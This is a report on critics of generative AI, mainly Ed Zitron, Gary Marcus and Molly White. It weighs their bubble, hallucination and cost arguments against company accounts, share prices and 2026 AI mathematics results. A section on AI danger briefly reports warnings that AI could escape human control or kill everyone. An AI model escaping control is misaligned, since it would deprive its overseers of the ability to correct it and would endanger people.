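# Ed Zitron and other critics of generative AI: Gary Marcus, Molly White, Brian Merchant, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna

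## Zitron's argument that generative AI is a bubble, and its record

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code from patterns learned from large amounts of data. Its best-known products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models (LLMs), which companies train to predict text. Several writers and academics dispute the industry's claims about the software's abilities, profits and effect on work. Ed Zitron is the most prominent of those who call generative AI a financial bubble.

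Zitron came to the subject from public relations. A *WIRED* profile, quoted at length in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), describes his small publicity firm, EZPR, and the newsletter and podcast he built up alongside it. The newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, began as a hobby. *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) put its subscriber count at nearly 115,000 in August. The paid edition and the podcast, *Better Offline*, are now his business.

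This report also covers five other critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that LLMs remain unreliable and that making them larger will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Molly White, a software engineer and writer, became known for documenting the failures of the cryptocurrency industry. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, examines how employers' use of AI affects workers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that LLMs string together plausible text without understanding it. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con* with Bender.

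Zitron's argument uses a few financial terms. Training is the costly process of building or updating a model before customers use it. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, which costs money every time. A company that loses money on training may earn it back later from inference, but if it loses money on every answer, more customers mean larger losses. Both training and inference need data centers and chips, and spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure.

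A bubble is investment at prices that later earnings cannot justify, whether or not the technology is useful. *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an April 2026 essay in The Argument criticizing Zitron, gives the usual example of Pets.com, which failed even though the internet became at least as important as investors in the late 1990s had hoped.

### The steps of the argument

Zitron dates his interest to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff rallied to him in a way that struck Zitron as cultish. He then tried to find out how much the large technology companies earned from AI, and found that none wanted to give a figure. *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), a long and fairly combative interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, covers the case that grew out of this search.

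Zitron's argument starts from running costs. He told Bateman that he did not think any AI company made a profit on inference, even before paying for training, staff or buildings. He argues that customers do not notice this because investors' money holds the price down. In Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he accused the heads of both companies of hiding the true cost behind subscriptions. One of his examples is a group of people who used $1,000 to $2,000 of computing in a week on OpenAI's coding agent while paying $200 a month. The Argument replies that an all-you-can-eat restaurant also loses money on its hungriest guests. That seems right as far as it goes, since the cost of serving the heaviest users does not show what the average user costs.

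Zitron contrasts these costs with weak revenue. When Bateman suggested that ChatGPT could carry advertisements, Zitron pointed to Perplexity, an AI search engine that took in $20,000 from advertising in 2024. He also rejects the comparison with companies that lost money for years before making a profit. By his figures, Amazon's cloud business cost about $68 billion in today's money over nine years, and Uber burned about $33 billion. He puts the cost of infrastructure for OpenAI alone at more than $100 billion.

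Zitron reports in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%* that Microsoft has spent $261.3 billion on capital expenditures since the start of 2022, and that OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of its revenue in fiscal 2026, or at least 70% of its AI revenue. If so, much of the demand for Microsoft's new data centers comes from one customer, which spends more than it earns. Some in the industry expect returns around 2030, but Zitron said in IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’* that nothing supported that date.

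Zitron expects the bubble to end in what he calls a "subprime AI crisis". The name refers to American subprime mortgages before 2008, many of which had low initial rates that later jumped. He argues that hundreds of startups have built products on models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell below cost. In his account, the two companies will eventually have to charge what the models cost to run, and the startups' costs will rise sharply. If the startups then cut back, the data centers will lose the demand that was supposed to pay for them.

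Bateman asked whether a listener had to think poorly of the technology to accept all this. Zitron said that the finances override any hope for it, but he also said that the models had stopped improving: "What we're seeing today is pretty much what they're always gonna be like." His financial argument depends on that claim more than he acknowledges. If models get better and cheaper, the same data center can sell more valuable work, and a loss in 2025 is a much less reliable guide to 2027.

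### OpenAI's inference bill

Zitron's most substantial evidence is a set of leaked documents on OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, which rents it computing power through its Azure cloud service. He published the figures in November 2025 in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. For each quarter from January 2024 to September 2025, they show how much OpenAI spent on inference at Azure and how much Microsoft received under an agreement that entitles it to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Zitron multiplied Microsoft's receipts by five to estimate OpenAI's revenue.

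| Period | Inference on Azure | Microsoft's share | Revenue implied (share × 5) | Inference ÷ implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.77bn | $0.49bn | $2.47bn | 1.5 |
| January–June 2025 | $5.02bn | $0.45bn | $2.27bn | 2.2 |
| July–September 2025 | $3.65bn | $0.41bn | $2.06bn | 1.8 |
| Whole period | $12.4bn | $1.36bn | $6.8bn | 1.8 |

By these figures, OpenAI spent nearly two dollars on answering requests for every dollar it took in. Zitron wrote "at least" before each revenue figure, because multiplying by five leaves out the share Microsoft pays OpenAI of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, and any further payments connected with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The trade site The Decoder also treated the result as a minimum. The inference figure leaves out training, salaries and any computing that OpenAI bought elsewhere.

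Zitron was less cautious in his conclusion. He wrote that he could not see how OpenAI would reach the $13 billion of revenue it had projected for 2025.

Seven months later Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026), and $3.7 billion for 2024, according to Quartz (2026). His method had implied at least $2.47 billion for 2024, about two thirds of the audited figure. Its minimum for the first nine months of 2025, $4.3 billion, was a poor guide to revenue for the full year.

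Zitron's cost figures are harder to reconcile with the leaked accounts. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* gives OpenAI's "cost of revenue", roughly the cost of serving customers, as $7.5 billion for all of 2025. Zitron had reported that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference on Azure alone in nine months. Perhaps OpenAI records part of its inference costs under research or marketing. That would be consistent with the accounts, which show that OpenAI paid Microsoft a total of $17.2 billion that year and recorded $10.59 billion of it as research and development.

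If Zitron's inference figures are right and the fourth-quarter bill only equaled the third's, the inference bill for 2025 would be about $12.3 billion, slightly less than the audited revenue. That would leave a thin margin for a software company, but costs would be far below twice revenue.

OpenAI is still unprofitable. In 2025 it had costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, nearly two thirds of what Uber burned in its whole history by Zitron's count. Zitron deserves the credit for making audited figures public. But the largest cost was developing new models, with $19.18 billion going to research and development, while his argument emphasizes the cost of answering questions with existing models.

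### The forecasts

The programmer Dan Luu made the most detailed check of Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which appeared by the start of September 2026. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without favoring correct or incorrect ones, and read or skimmed the posts behind them. He dropped the predictions that nobody could test and some that ChatGPT had misread. He found that Zitron was wrong about nearly everything that had come due, and that his reasoning was wrong too.

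Luu discusses one example at length, a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Meta, Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared the claim with the companies' results. Profit here means operating income, and the percentages are growth over the previous year.

| Company | Measure | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
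|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Revenue | $165bn (+22%) | $201bn (+22%) | $117bn (+30%) |
| Meta | Profit | $69bn (+48%) | $83bn (+20%) | $42bn (+10%) |
| Alphabet (Google) | Revenue | $350bn (+14%) | $403bn (+15%) | $230bn (+23%) |
| Alphabet (Google) | Profit | $112bn (+33%) | $129bn (+15%) | $80bn (+30%) |
| Microsoft | Revenue | $262bn (+15%) | $305bn (+17%) | $173bn (+18%) |
| Microsoft | Profit | $118bn (+17%) | $143bn (+21%) | $79bn (+19%) |

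These companies are not dying, but the table doesn't show whether their AI spending will pay off, since most of Meta's money comes from advertising. Meta's profit has grown much more slowly than its sales in 2026.

Other predictions were more clearly wrong. Zitron thought $10 billion was an implausible price for Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, but it sold for $60 billion. He wrote that Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million. Asked when the bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026". Luu also cites errors that the journalist Timothy B. Lee found in Zitron's spreadsheet estimating Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Zitron had skipped the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. His total came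 out lower than the company's figures, and the gap looked suspicious until someone corrected the dates.

Luu writes with open contempt, and his list is not a random sample, because it started from a chatbot's selection. But he shows some fairness in what he leaves out. Zitron's detractors often cite a forecast that OpenAI would collapse within one or two years. Luu doesn't count it as a failure, because Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. For the same reason, Luu thinks the forecast is nearly meaningless. He also writes that his review almost certainly contains several errors, and he updated it when a reader pointed out that one prediction was probably about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5.

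The Argument traces how Zitron's case has changed by comparing his article of March 2024, on whether AI had peaked, with one of April 2026. The earlier article's argument was about business. Companies said on earnings calls that AI had added nothing to their revenue, and Zitron reasoned that the products would have to improve greatly before anyone made money. That summer he predicted that they would not, saying that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". This prediction was specific enough to test, and it proved wrong. By 2026, according to the essay, about 30% of Fortune 500 companies had enterprise agreements with a leading AI startup and more than half of Americans used a chatbot every week.

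Zitron's 2026 article is less about customers and more about his suspicion that the companies invent their revenue, and it compares them to Enron and FTX. He conceded that he had no proof of one such suspicion, that OpenAI counts free usage as sales. The audited accounts he obtained two months later are evidence against the broader suspicion, at least for 2025.

The essay also points out a tension between Zitron's claim that the industry is building far more data centers than it can fill and his claim that many of the promised data centers are not being built. Building fewer should mean a smaller glut. Both claims can be true, since a half-finished site may leave its owner with debts and no tenant, but Zitron would have to explain who loses money in each case.

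Zitron's manifesto of August 2026 is milder about the technology than his reputation suggests. He calls LLMs interesting, grants that they do more than they used to and says they can speed up small pieces of work. He denies the charge that he never uses them, and describes spending half an hour with a chatbot fixing an add-on for his son's Minecraft game, more or less successfully. He objects to more than a trillion dollars of capital expenditure on a tool he would never trust with anything important.

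This is a fair report of one man's experience, but it is weak evidence of what businesses get for their money. Other users describe quite different experiences. Luu reports building a new engine for text searches, including its own compiler, with only minutes of human attention. He thinks the project would once have cost more than a million dollars in programmers' time.

In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, the Canadian blogger Nick Heer (2026) says he wants criticism of AI in the popular press, but thinks financial experts and more careful journalists make the case better than Zitron does. Several sympathetic readers agree. The newsletter Transformer says it mostly disagrees with Zitron, but its *Nine AI predictions for 2026* judged a crash "highly likely" because valuations were so far out of line with the business.

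### Whether cheaper AI is only a subsidy

When people tell Zitron that AI is getting cheaper, he answers that only the price has fallen. In the interview with Bateman and Zitron, he says "this is just subsidies". The objection has some merit, because most measurements of the cost of AI are based on what customers pay.

The difficulty is how far the cost has fallen. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, fell about thirteenfold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents, or 1/750 as much, less than eighteen months later.

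If the real cost had not fallen, a company selling at the new price would recover about a seventh of one percent of its expenses. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 covered about 96% of its operating costs. The comparison is rough, since the cheapest model at a given score may not be Anthropic's, and flat-rate subscriptions may well lose money on some customers. Still, subsidy can explain only a small part of a price drop that large.

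Zitron's documents show OpenAI's inference spending rising from $547 million to $3.65 billion a quarter in under two years. Spending can rise even as each answer of a given quality gets cheaper, if people ask many more questions, and harder ones.

Epoch has also worked out what GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, earned over its life, in an analysis that The Argument summarizes. OpenAI made money by serving the model, but not enough to recover its development cost before the next one replaced it. This is a more serious worry for investors than Zitron's version. A company in that position depends on each new model earning more than the last, or on its rivals giving up first. Zitron cannot easily make this argument himself, because he denies that serving the models makes money.

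### The accounts and share prices of autumn 2026

Drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, leaked to the press before the full version came out on October 26. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first six months of the year, among the largest half-year losses any company has recorded.

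Nine tenths of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and the rule requires it to record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes had in effect already converted to shares.

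The loss from operations was $693 million, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity. Readers may discount that figure, since share-based pay is a real cost to the other shareholders. The cash flow is harder to dispute. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier.

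These results fit poorly with what Zitron told Bateman in November 2025, that Uber's $33 billion in losses was nothing compared with the losses of OpenAI or Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. However, Zitron also counts data centers that partners pay for, which makes the total much higher.

Share prices have given Zitron's argument more support. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, from 24/7 Wall St., reports that the main index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November.

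Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18. They opened at $111.50 the next day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*) and fell below $83 on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The fall came after Zitron's end-of-June deadline for the crash, and it does not yet show that earlier buyers paid more than the company's earnings will justify.

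They did pay for a great deal of growth. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's value the day after it listed at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. According to EconoTimes, the prospectus lists $900.9 billion of committed spending on infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Without further growth, Anthropic would need more than thirteen years of sales to cover this spending.

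## Gary Marcus and the technical limits of language models

Anthropic can meet its commitments only if customers keep finding more work for its models. Gary Marcus has doubted since 2023 that the industry will find enough work, because he thinks more data and chips cannot make LLMs reliable. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and once sold a machine learning company to Uber. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he became prominent in 2023, when he sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing and both urged politicians to consider regulation.

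### Why predicting text leads to errors

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given everything before it. Marcus told Goldman Sachs in 2023 that this was basically autocomplete, trained on a large part of the internet. He objects that a likely sentence can still be false. The model learns which words tend to go together, a false sentence can fit those patterns as well as a true one, and prediction alone includes no step that checks the facts. Researchers call the resulting fabrications hallucinations.

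Marcus likes to make the point with small, silly failures. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he describes a test that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. In their prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and then adding "You are now dead."

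Marcus blamed such errors on deep learning, the method behind LLMs, rather than on a shortage of data. Deep learning trains large neural networks to recognize patterns. He thought it worked best where rough results were good enough, such as finding the rabbits in a photo collection. It did badly on cases unlike the examples it was trained on. For instance, a Tesla that was driving itself failed to recognize either a person in the middle of the road or the stop sign they were holding up, and the human driver had to take over.

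OpenAI was betting that larger models would fix this. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his collaborators at the company had found "scaling laws", under which language models improved steadily as they were trained on more data. Marcus replied that the laws described how well a model predicted words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that they were only observed trends, which might stop. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

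Marcus wanted to add symbols, meaning codes that stand for things, and rules for operating on them. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program works out that x is 14, and the same rule works for any other y, however unfamiliar. A neural network that has learned from examples isn't guaranteed to apply the rule correctly to new values. Marcus's favorite evidence in 2022 was a competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so memorizing the map doesn't help. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus still wanted to keep neural networks, because symbolic systems had done poorly at recognizing images and speech, so he favored hybrids of the two, now usually called neurosymbolic AI.

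For hallucinations, the missing part would be what researchers often call a world model, a record of what exists and how things are related that the system can update and check its sentences against. In the juice example, this record would include the fact that both kinds are safe to drink. In *CONFIRMED*, a November 2024 post, Marcus writes that hallucinations have no principled cure in a system without explicit facts and tools for reasoning about them.

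### From hallucinations to thin profits

Marcus began writing about the finances of generative AI in August 2023, three months before the events that drew Zitron to the subject. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, he pointed out that investors expected trillion-dollar markets from an industry with rumored revenue in the hundreds of millions. He thought the tools would keep their users among programmers, who can find and fix the errors, and marketers who need a lot of mediocre copy. Other customers need answers they can trust. If nobody could fix hallucinations, he wrote, the industry probably would not make a trillion dollars a year, and the bubble could easily burst.

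Marcus soon added an argument about competition. The companies use similar methods on similar data, so their products are similar. Customers can then switch to whichever is cheapest, prices fall, and profits stay thin because training keeps getting more expensive. Marcus dates this argument to the article after "Dud". In March 2024, in *It’s been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, he wrote that OpenAI had "not a huge moat", meaning no lasting protection against rivals, and that price wars would follow.

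The argument from competition is better than the argument from hallucinations, which fails if the models become reliable enough for most customers. The argument from competition could hold even if the models became superb, because the benefit might go to customers instead of the companies. It is also better than Zitron's claim that every answer loses money.

The doubts about revenue now look wrong. Marcus allowed in 2023 that revenue could grow a thousandfold, but called the idea very speculative. Anthropic's sales alone in the third quarter of 2026 amount to about $67 billion a year, more than sixty times any figure that could be called "hundreds of millions". His forecast about prices has been much more accurate, if Epoch AI's estimate that they fall thirteenfold a year is roughly right. It is too early to judge his forecast about profits. Anthropic roughly broke even on its operations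 in the first half of 2026, which fits the forecast, but fast-growing companies often choose to spend what they earn.

Marcus returned to the subject on November 13, 2026, a week after the Nasdaq's sharp fall. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) reports that over six months Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost 29% of its value, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. Marcus worried most about Nvidia's second role, financing other AI companies. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, and Marcus thought the interim successor might be less willing to act as "everybody's banker". While he was making this case live on CNBC, the host interrupted to report that Nscale, another computing company, had overcommitted itself.

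He admits in the post that the high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. He suggests, without offering evidence, that code written by AI may have caused a large Microsoft outage. He also thought the trouble at Nvidia could jeopardize Anthropic's sale of shares. The sale went ahead five days later, though the shares soon fell below the offer price.

### Whether a bubble needs bad technology

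In a November 2025 Carnegie interview with Bateman, Zitron said that Marcus had been very early in pointing out the diminishing returns of LLMs. Bateman then distinguished critics of the technology, such as Marcus, from critics of the finances, such as Zitron, and asked whether the financial case depends on the technology being bad.

Zitron answered that LLMs were not a bad idea on their face, and might even be good if they did not cost five to ten times their revenue. (He also objected to theft and pollution.) Pets.com shows that this position is coherent.

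But when Bateman suggested that better models might command higher prices, Zitron answered with claims about the technology rather than the companies' finances. He said that if his grandmother had wheels she would be a bicycle, that the companies were running out of training data, and that GPT-5 had been a "damp squib". He had also calculated that the big technology companies would need $2 trillion of extra revenue from AI by 2030 to justify their spending. How far-fetched that figure is depends on what the models can do by then.

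The release of GPT-5, which Altman said OpenAI had "totally screwed up", led to a backlash. In *‘It’s almost tragic’*, Lichtenberg (2025) presented that backlash as validation of what Marcus had been saying for years.

Bateman's last suggestion was that so much money was pouring in that it might lead the companies to some other method, such as neurosymbolic reasoning. Zitron saw no sign that they were working on one: "It's all large language models." Marcus has made much the same complaint. In an essay for Fortune (2025), he put the bet on reaching AGI by adding data and chips at around half a trillion dollars, and he thinks it was placed on the wrong method. Unlike Zitron, though, he has an alternative in mind. Marcus has written that he believes AI could someday be a trillion-dollar annual market, but that getting there will take a more reliable kind of AI, perhaps a neurosymbolic one.

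### The proofs of 2026

Marcus has announced the slowdown several times. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already" near diminishing returns. In April 2024, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he saw "numerous signs" of the slowdown. He declared it confirmed that November. A month later he listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses of GPT-3 that nobody had come close to solving robustly.

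The models then did best in mathematics. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In September OpenAI's AI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, as Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. The company released 377 more results in October.

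Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

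Two days after the announcement, Marcus responded in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were reading too much into it. An exceptional mathematician had guided Claude for months. The work also relied on Lean and its library, mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people formalized over several years. Biology and business have nothing comparable, and their answers are much harder to check. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

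The point about guidance applies to this proof but not to the earlier batch. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Marcus had also heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, but Torres lists two mathematicians who were already discussing what its new ideas might lead to in number theory. Marcus gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages, but Alpöge admitted the following day that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it is about 60,000 pages long, so Marcus's description of it as "hardly elegant" is probably still fair.

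Others object that people learn little from such proofs. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the Navier-Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof should give people insight. This is a reasonable complaint about what the proofs are worth to mathematicians, but it has little bearing on whether the models can reason.

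Claude working with the proof checker Lean would seem to count as neurosymbolic AI by Marcus's 2022 description of hybrids, which combine deep learning with symbol manipulation. In his post, Marcus calls Lean "symbolic AI" and stresses how much depended on it, but he does not use the word "neurosymbolic". A third-party page, You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus*, quotes him as saying that some recent systems, which add reasoning steps and tools to a neural network, "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

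If so, his technical advice has held up better than his view of the industry, since the companies he criticized built the hybrids. Lean only checks arguments. Claude, the part of the system Marcus trusts least, did much of the work of coming up with the argument, alongside Alpöge.

In December 2024, Marcus told the technology journalist Casey Newton that if generative AI did improve, the cause would probably be something other than more data and computing. That qualification protects his claim about scaling but not his claim about money, because customers do not care which technique made a model better. Zitron's November 2025 statement that the models "aren't getting better" had no such qualification and was wrong.

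Marcus's reply is strongest on whether AI's answers can be checked. He predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verifiable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far this looks right. For ordinary business, he cites studies that found little return on AI spending, as well as companies that boasted about AI and then rehired people. Software falls in between, since a programmer can test a program by running it. That may be why Dan Luu could rely on AI for his search engine.

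### Newton's two camps and the question of danger

Newton's exchange with Marcus was for *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a Platformer essay that annoyed many critics of AI. It divided AI's critics into two camps. People outside the industry, who write newsletters and post on social networks, mostly held that AI "is fake and sucks". People who build or study it mostly held that it is "real and dangerous", and Newton sided with them. He made Marcus his main example of the first view, though he conceded that Marcus did not exactly hold it. He complained that such critics focus on AI's weakest performance while others improve its best. He noted that GPT-4 correctly answered the prompts Marcus had used to expose earlier models' failures. Marcus replied that companies often train on the examples he publishes, and that the models still fail on slight variations.

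In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus rejected the division between bad AI and dangerous AI. He argued that a system can be both, because one that can't tell fact from falsehood can still produce propaganda or help choose targets for weapons. He also wrote that AGI would come, though not soon, and that LLMs would survive as one tool among many. He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns was reason to prepare immediately.

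In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the educator Benjamin Riley, a friend of Marcus, answered Newton with a longer list of camps and placed Marcus in several of them. He put Zitron in a "neo-Luddite wing" with Brian Merchant and granted that this group came closest to Newton's description. When Riley pressed Newton for skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the newsletter Pivot to AI. Newton's label fits Zitron's position in 2024 better than it fits Marcus's, though Zitron has since become milder about the technology.

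By autumn 2026 Marcus sounded much like the "real and dangerous" camp. On September 9, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he called for a public boycott after an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus does not worry much about extinction, because he thinks people are too widely spread and too resilient. He wrote that some of the companies' talk might be marketing and might exaggerate the risks, but that the risks were real and nobody had a plan for them.

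He repeated the warning on television. On September 29 he appeared in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). On October 5 he said that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In his October 24 post, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus adds deepfake pornography, phishing and a wave of hacking that month to the harms, but acknowledges that the effects on jobs have been smaller than some expected.

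Marcus's proposed remedy has changed little. In slides from about 2023, he called for a national AI agency in each country and an international one above them. Widely used systems would need approval before release, much as new drugs do in the United States, and audits afterwards.

Zitron's examples of danger in the Carnegie interview come from ordinary use. A friend of his who works in nuclear safety asked ChatGPT how to put out certain chemical fires, and several times got advice that would have caused an explosion. When Bateman mentioned the companies' prediction that AI would soon improve itself, Zitron replied that they had been saying such things for years, and he objected to giving them "the oxygen" to say more. He was responding to the companies' promises, but people who warn that AI may escape control usually assume the same rapid progress, and someone who dismisses that progress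 has little reason to fear the result. Marcus also suspects some salesmanship, but he wants a regulator in case the companies are right.

The two men still treat each other as allies. In his reply to Newton, Marcus mentions the economic questions "that Ed Zitron and I each often raise", names Zitron among the skeptics Newton had ignored, and quotes Zitron's description of the essay's rhetoric as "disgraceful". These references, and Zitron's credit to Marcus in the Carnegie interview, do not establish that either has been a guest on the other's platform. Merchant has a more direct link to Marcus, who announced him in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, from August 2023, as a guest on the final episode of Marcus's podcast series, *Humans versus Machines*.

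## Molly White and the comparison with cryptocurrency

Unlike Marcus, who has worked on AI for decades, Molly White came to it after writing about cryptocurrency, the technology industry's previous mania. Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people trade on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Promoters promised that blockchains would also support "web3", a new version of the internet that its users would own. On her website Web3 is Going Just Great, White lists projects that failed to keep such promises. Her second site, Follow the Crypto, tracks the industry's spending on American elections.

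White began editing Wikipedia at about twelve and is now one of its administrators. Her newsletter, *Citation Needed*, is named after the tag Wikipedia's editors put on unsupported claims, and she cites sources for her own claims in it. For example, an April 2024 issue cites a notice of appeal, a letter motion and a court order, each with its filing date. White makes her living from readers' payments but puts nothing behind a paywall.

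White's work is easier to check than Zitron's, because she mostly records what has already gone wrong and he makes forecasts. But a list of failures can't show how common failure is. On a podcast from EFF, a digital rights group, a host asked her whether she had seen any blockchain project go well. She answered that they work when speculation is the whole point, as with bitcoin.

White blames the tokens that public blockchains need to run. People buy them hoping that the price will rise, which gives a project's founders a reason to push up the price instead of pursuing the project's original purpose. She also thinks that many web3 companies worked backwards, choosing the blockchain first and then looking for a problem it might solve.

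### What White used AI for

White was slow to write about AI. She had spent years on cryptocurrency, a field that was nearly all hype, and worried that she would assume AI was the same. Her first tests went badly, and she privately dismissed the tools as more or less useless, but she changed her mind after spending more time with them. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (April 2024), she compares them to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern.

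White used ChatGPT to find words on the tip of her tongue, and Claude to proofread her newsletter. In the example she prints, Claude listed eight problems, of which five were real errors, though one of those was inside a quotation. One of the false alarms was a suggestion to change the 2024 dates on her court filings to 2023. She concluded that Claude was decent at the job, but that ordinary proofreading software also worked well and didn't invent mistakes.

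White found the tools more useful for programming. They wrote routine tests and fiddly bits of web design for her, and ChatGPT wrote a short script that converted a list of blogs from one file format to another and worked without changes. But when she worked on a browser extension, GitHub's Copilot kept suggesting plausible code that didn't run, and she turned it off.

White and Zitron both dismissed a Microsoft Super Bowl commercial that spring in which someone asked Copilot to write the code for a 3D open-world game. White tried the request, got an apology and a few lines of code that moved a character around, and called the commercial pure fantasy. Zitron, in The Nation's *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron* (2024), took it as a sign that even Microsoft couldn't think of a reason to need generative AI. He said that AI "costs too much and it does nothing". White, however,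 had used AI to help write a script, and she thinks critics who dismiss AI outright lose readers who have found it useful.

White objects that the benefits of generative AI are too small to justify its harms. She cites the electricity and water it uses, the badly paid contractors who label data and screen disturbing material, the writers losing work, and the deepfakes. She also doubts that many of the tasks AI does well are worth doing. For example, an email that one person uses AI to write and another uses AI to read may not have needed to be sent.

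White says she feels much the same about AI as about blockchains. Both do a poor job of much of what people try to do with them, and can't do what their makers say they one day might. But she considers AI more broadly useful. She also notes that bitcoin miners waste electricity on purpose, by performing millions of useless computations, while data centers do not.

White's statement that the tools were "not going to architect a project for you" was fair in 2024 but does not describe the software that built Dan Luu's search engine. In the newsletter *12 April 2026*, the technology analyst Evans (2026) also compares AI to interns, but asks readers to imagine a million of them, enough to listen to every customer call and report who is angry. Nobody would have hired people to do that, so White's question about whether the work is worth doing still applies. Evans also thinks it has become clear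 that AI agents will automate broad classes of software development, which people were already paying for.

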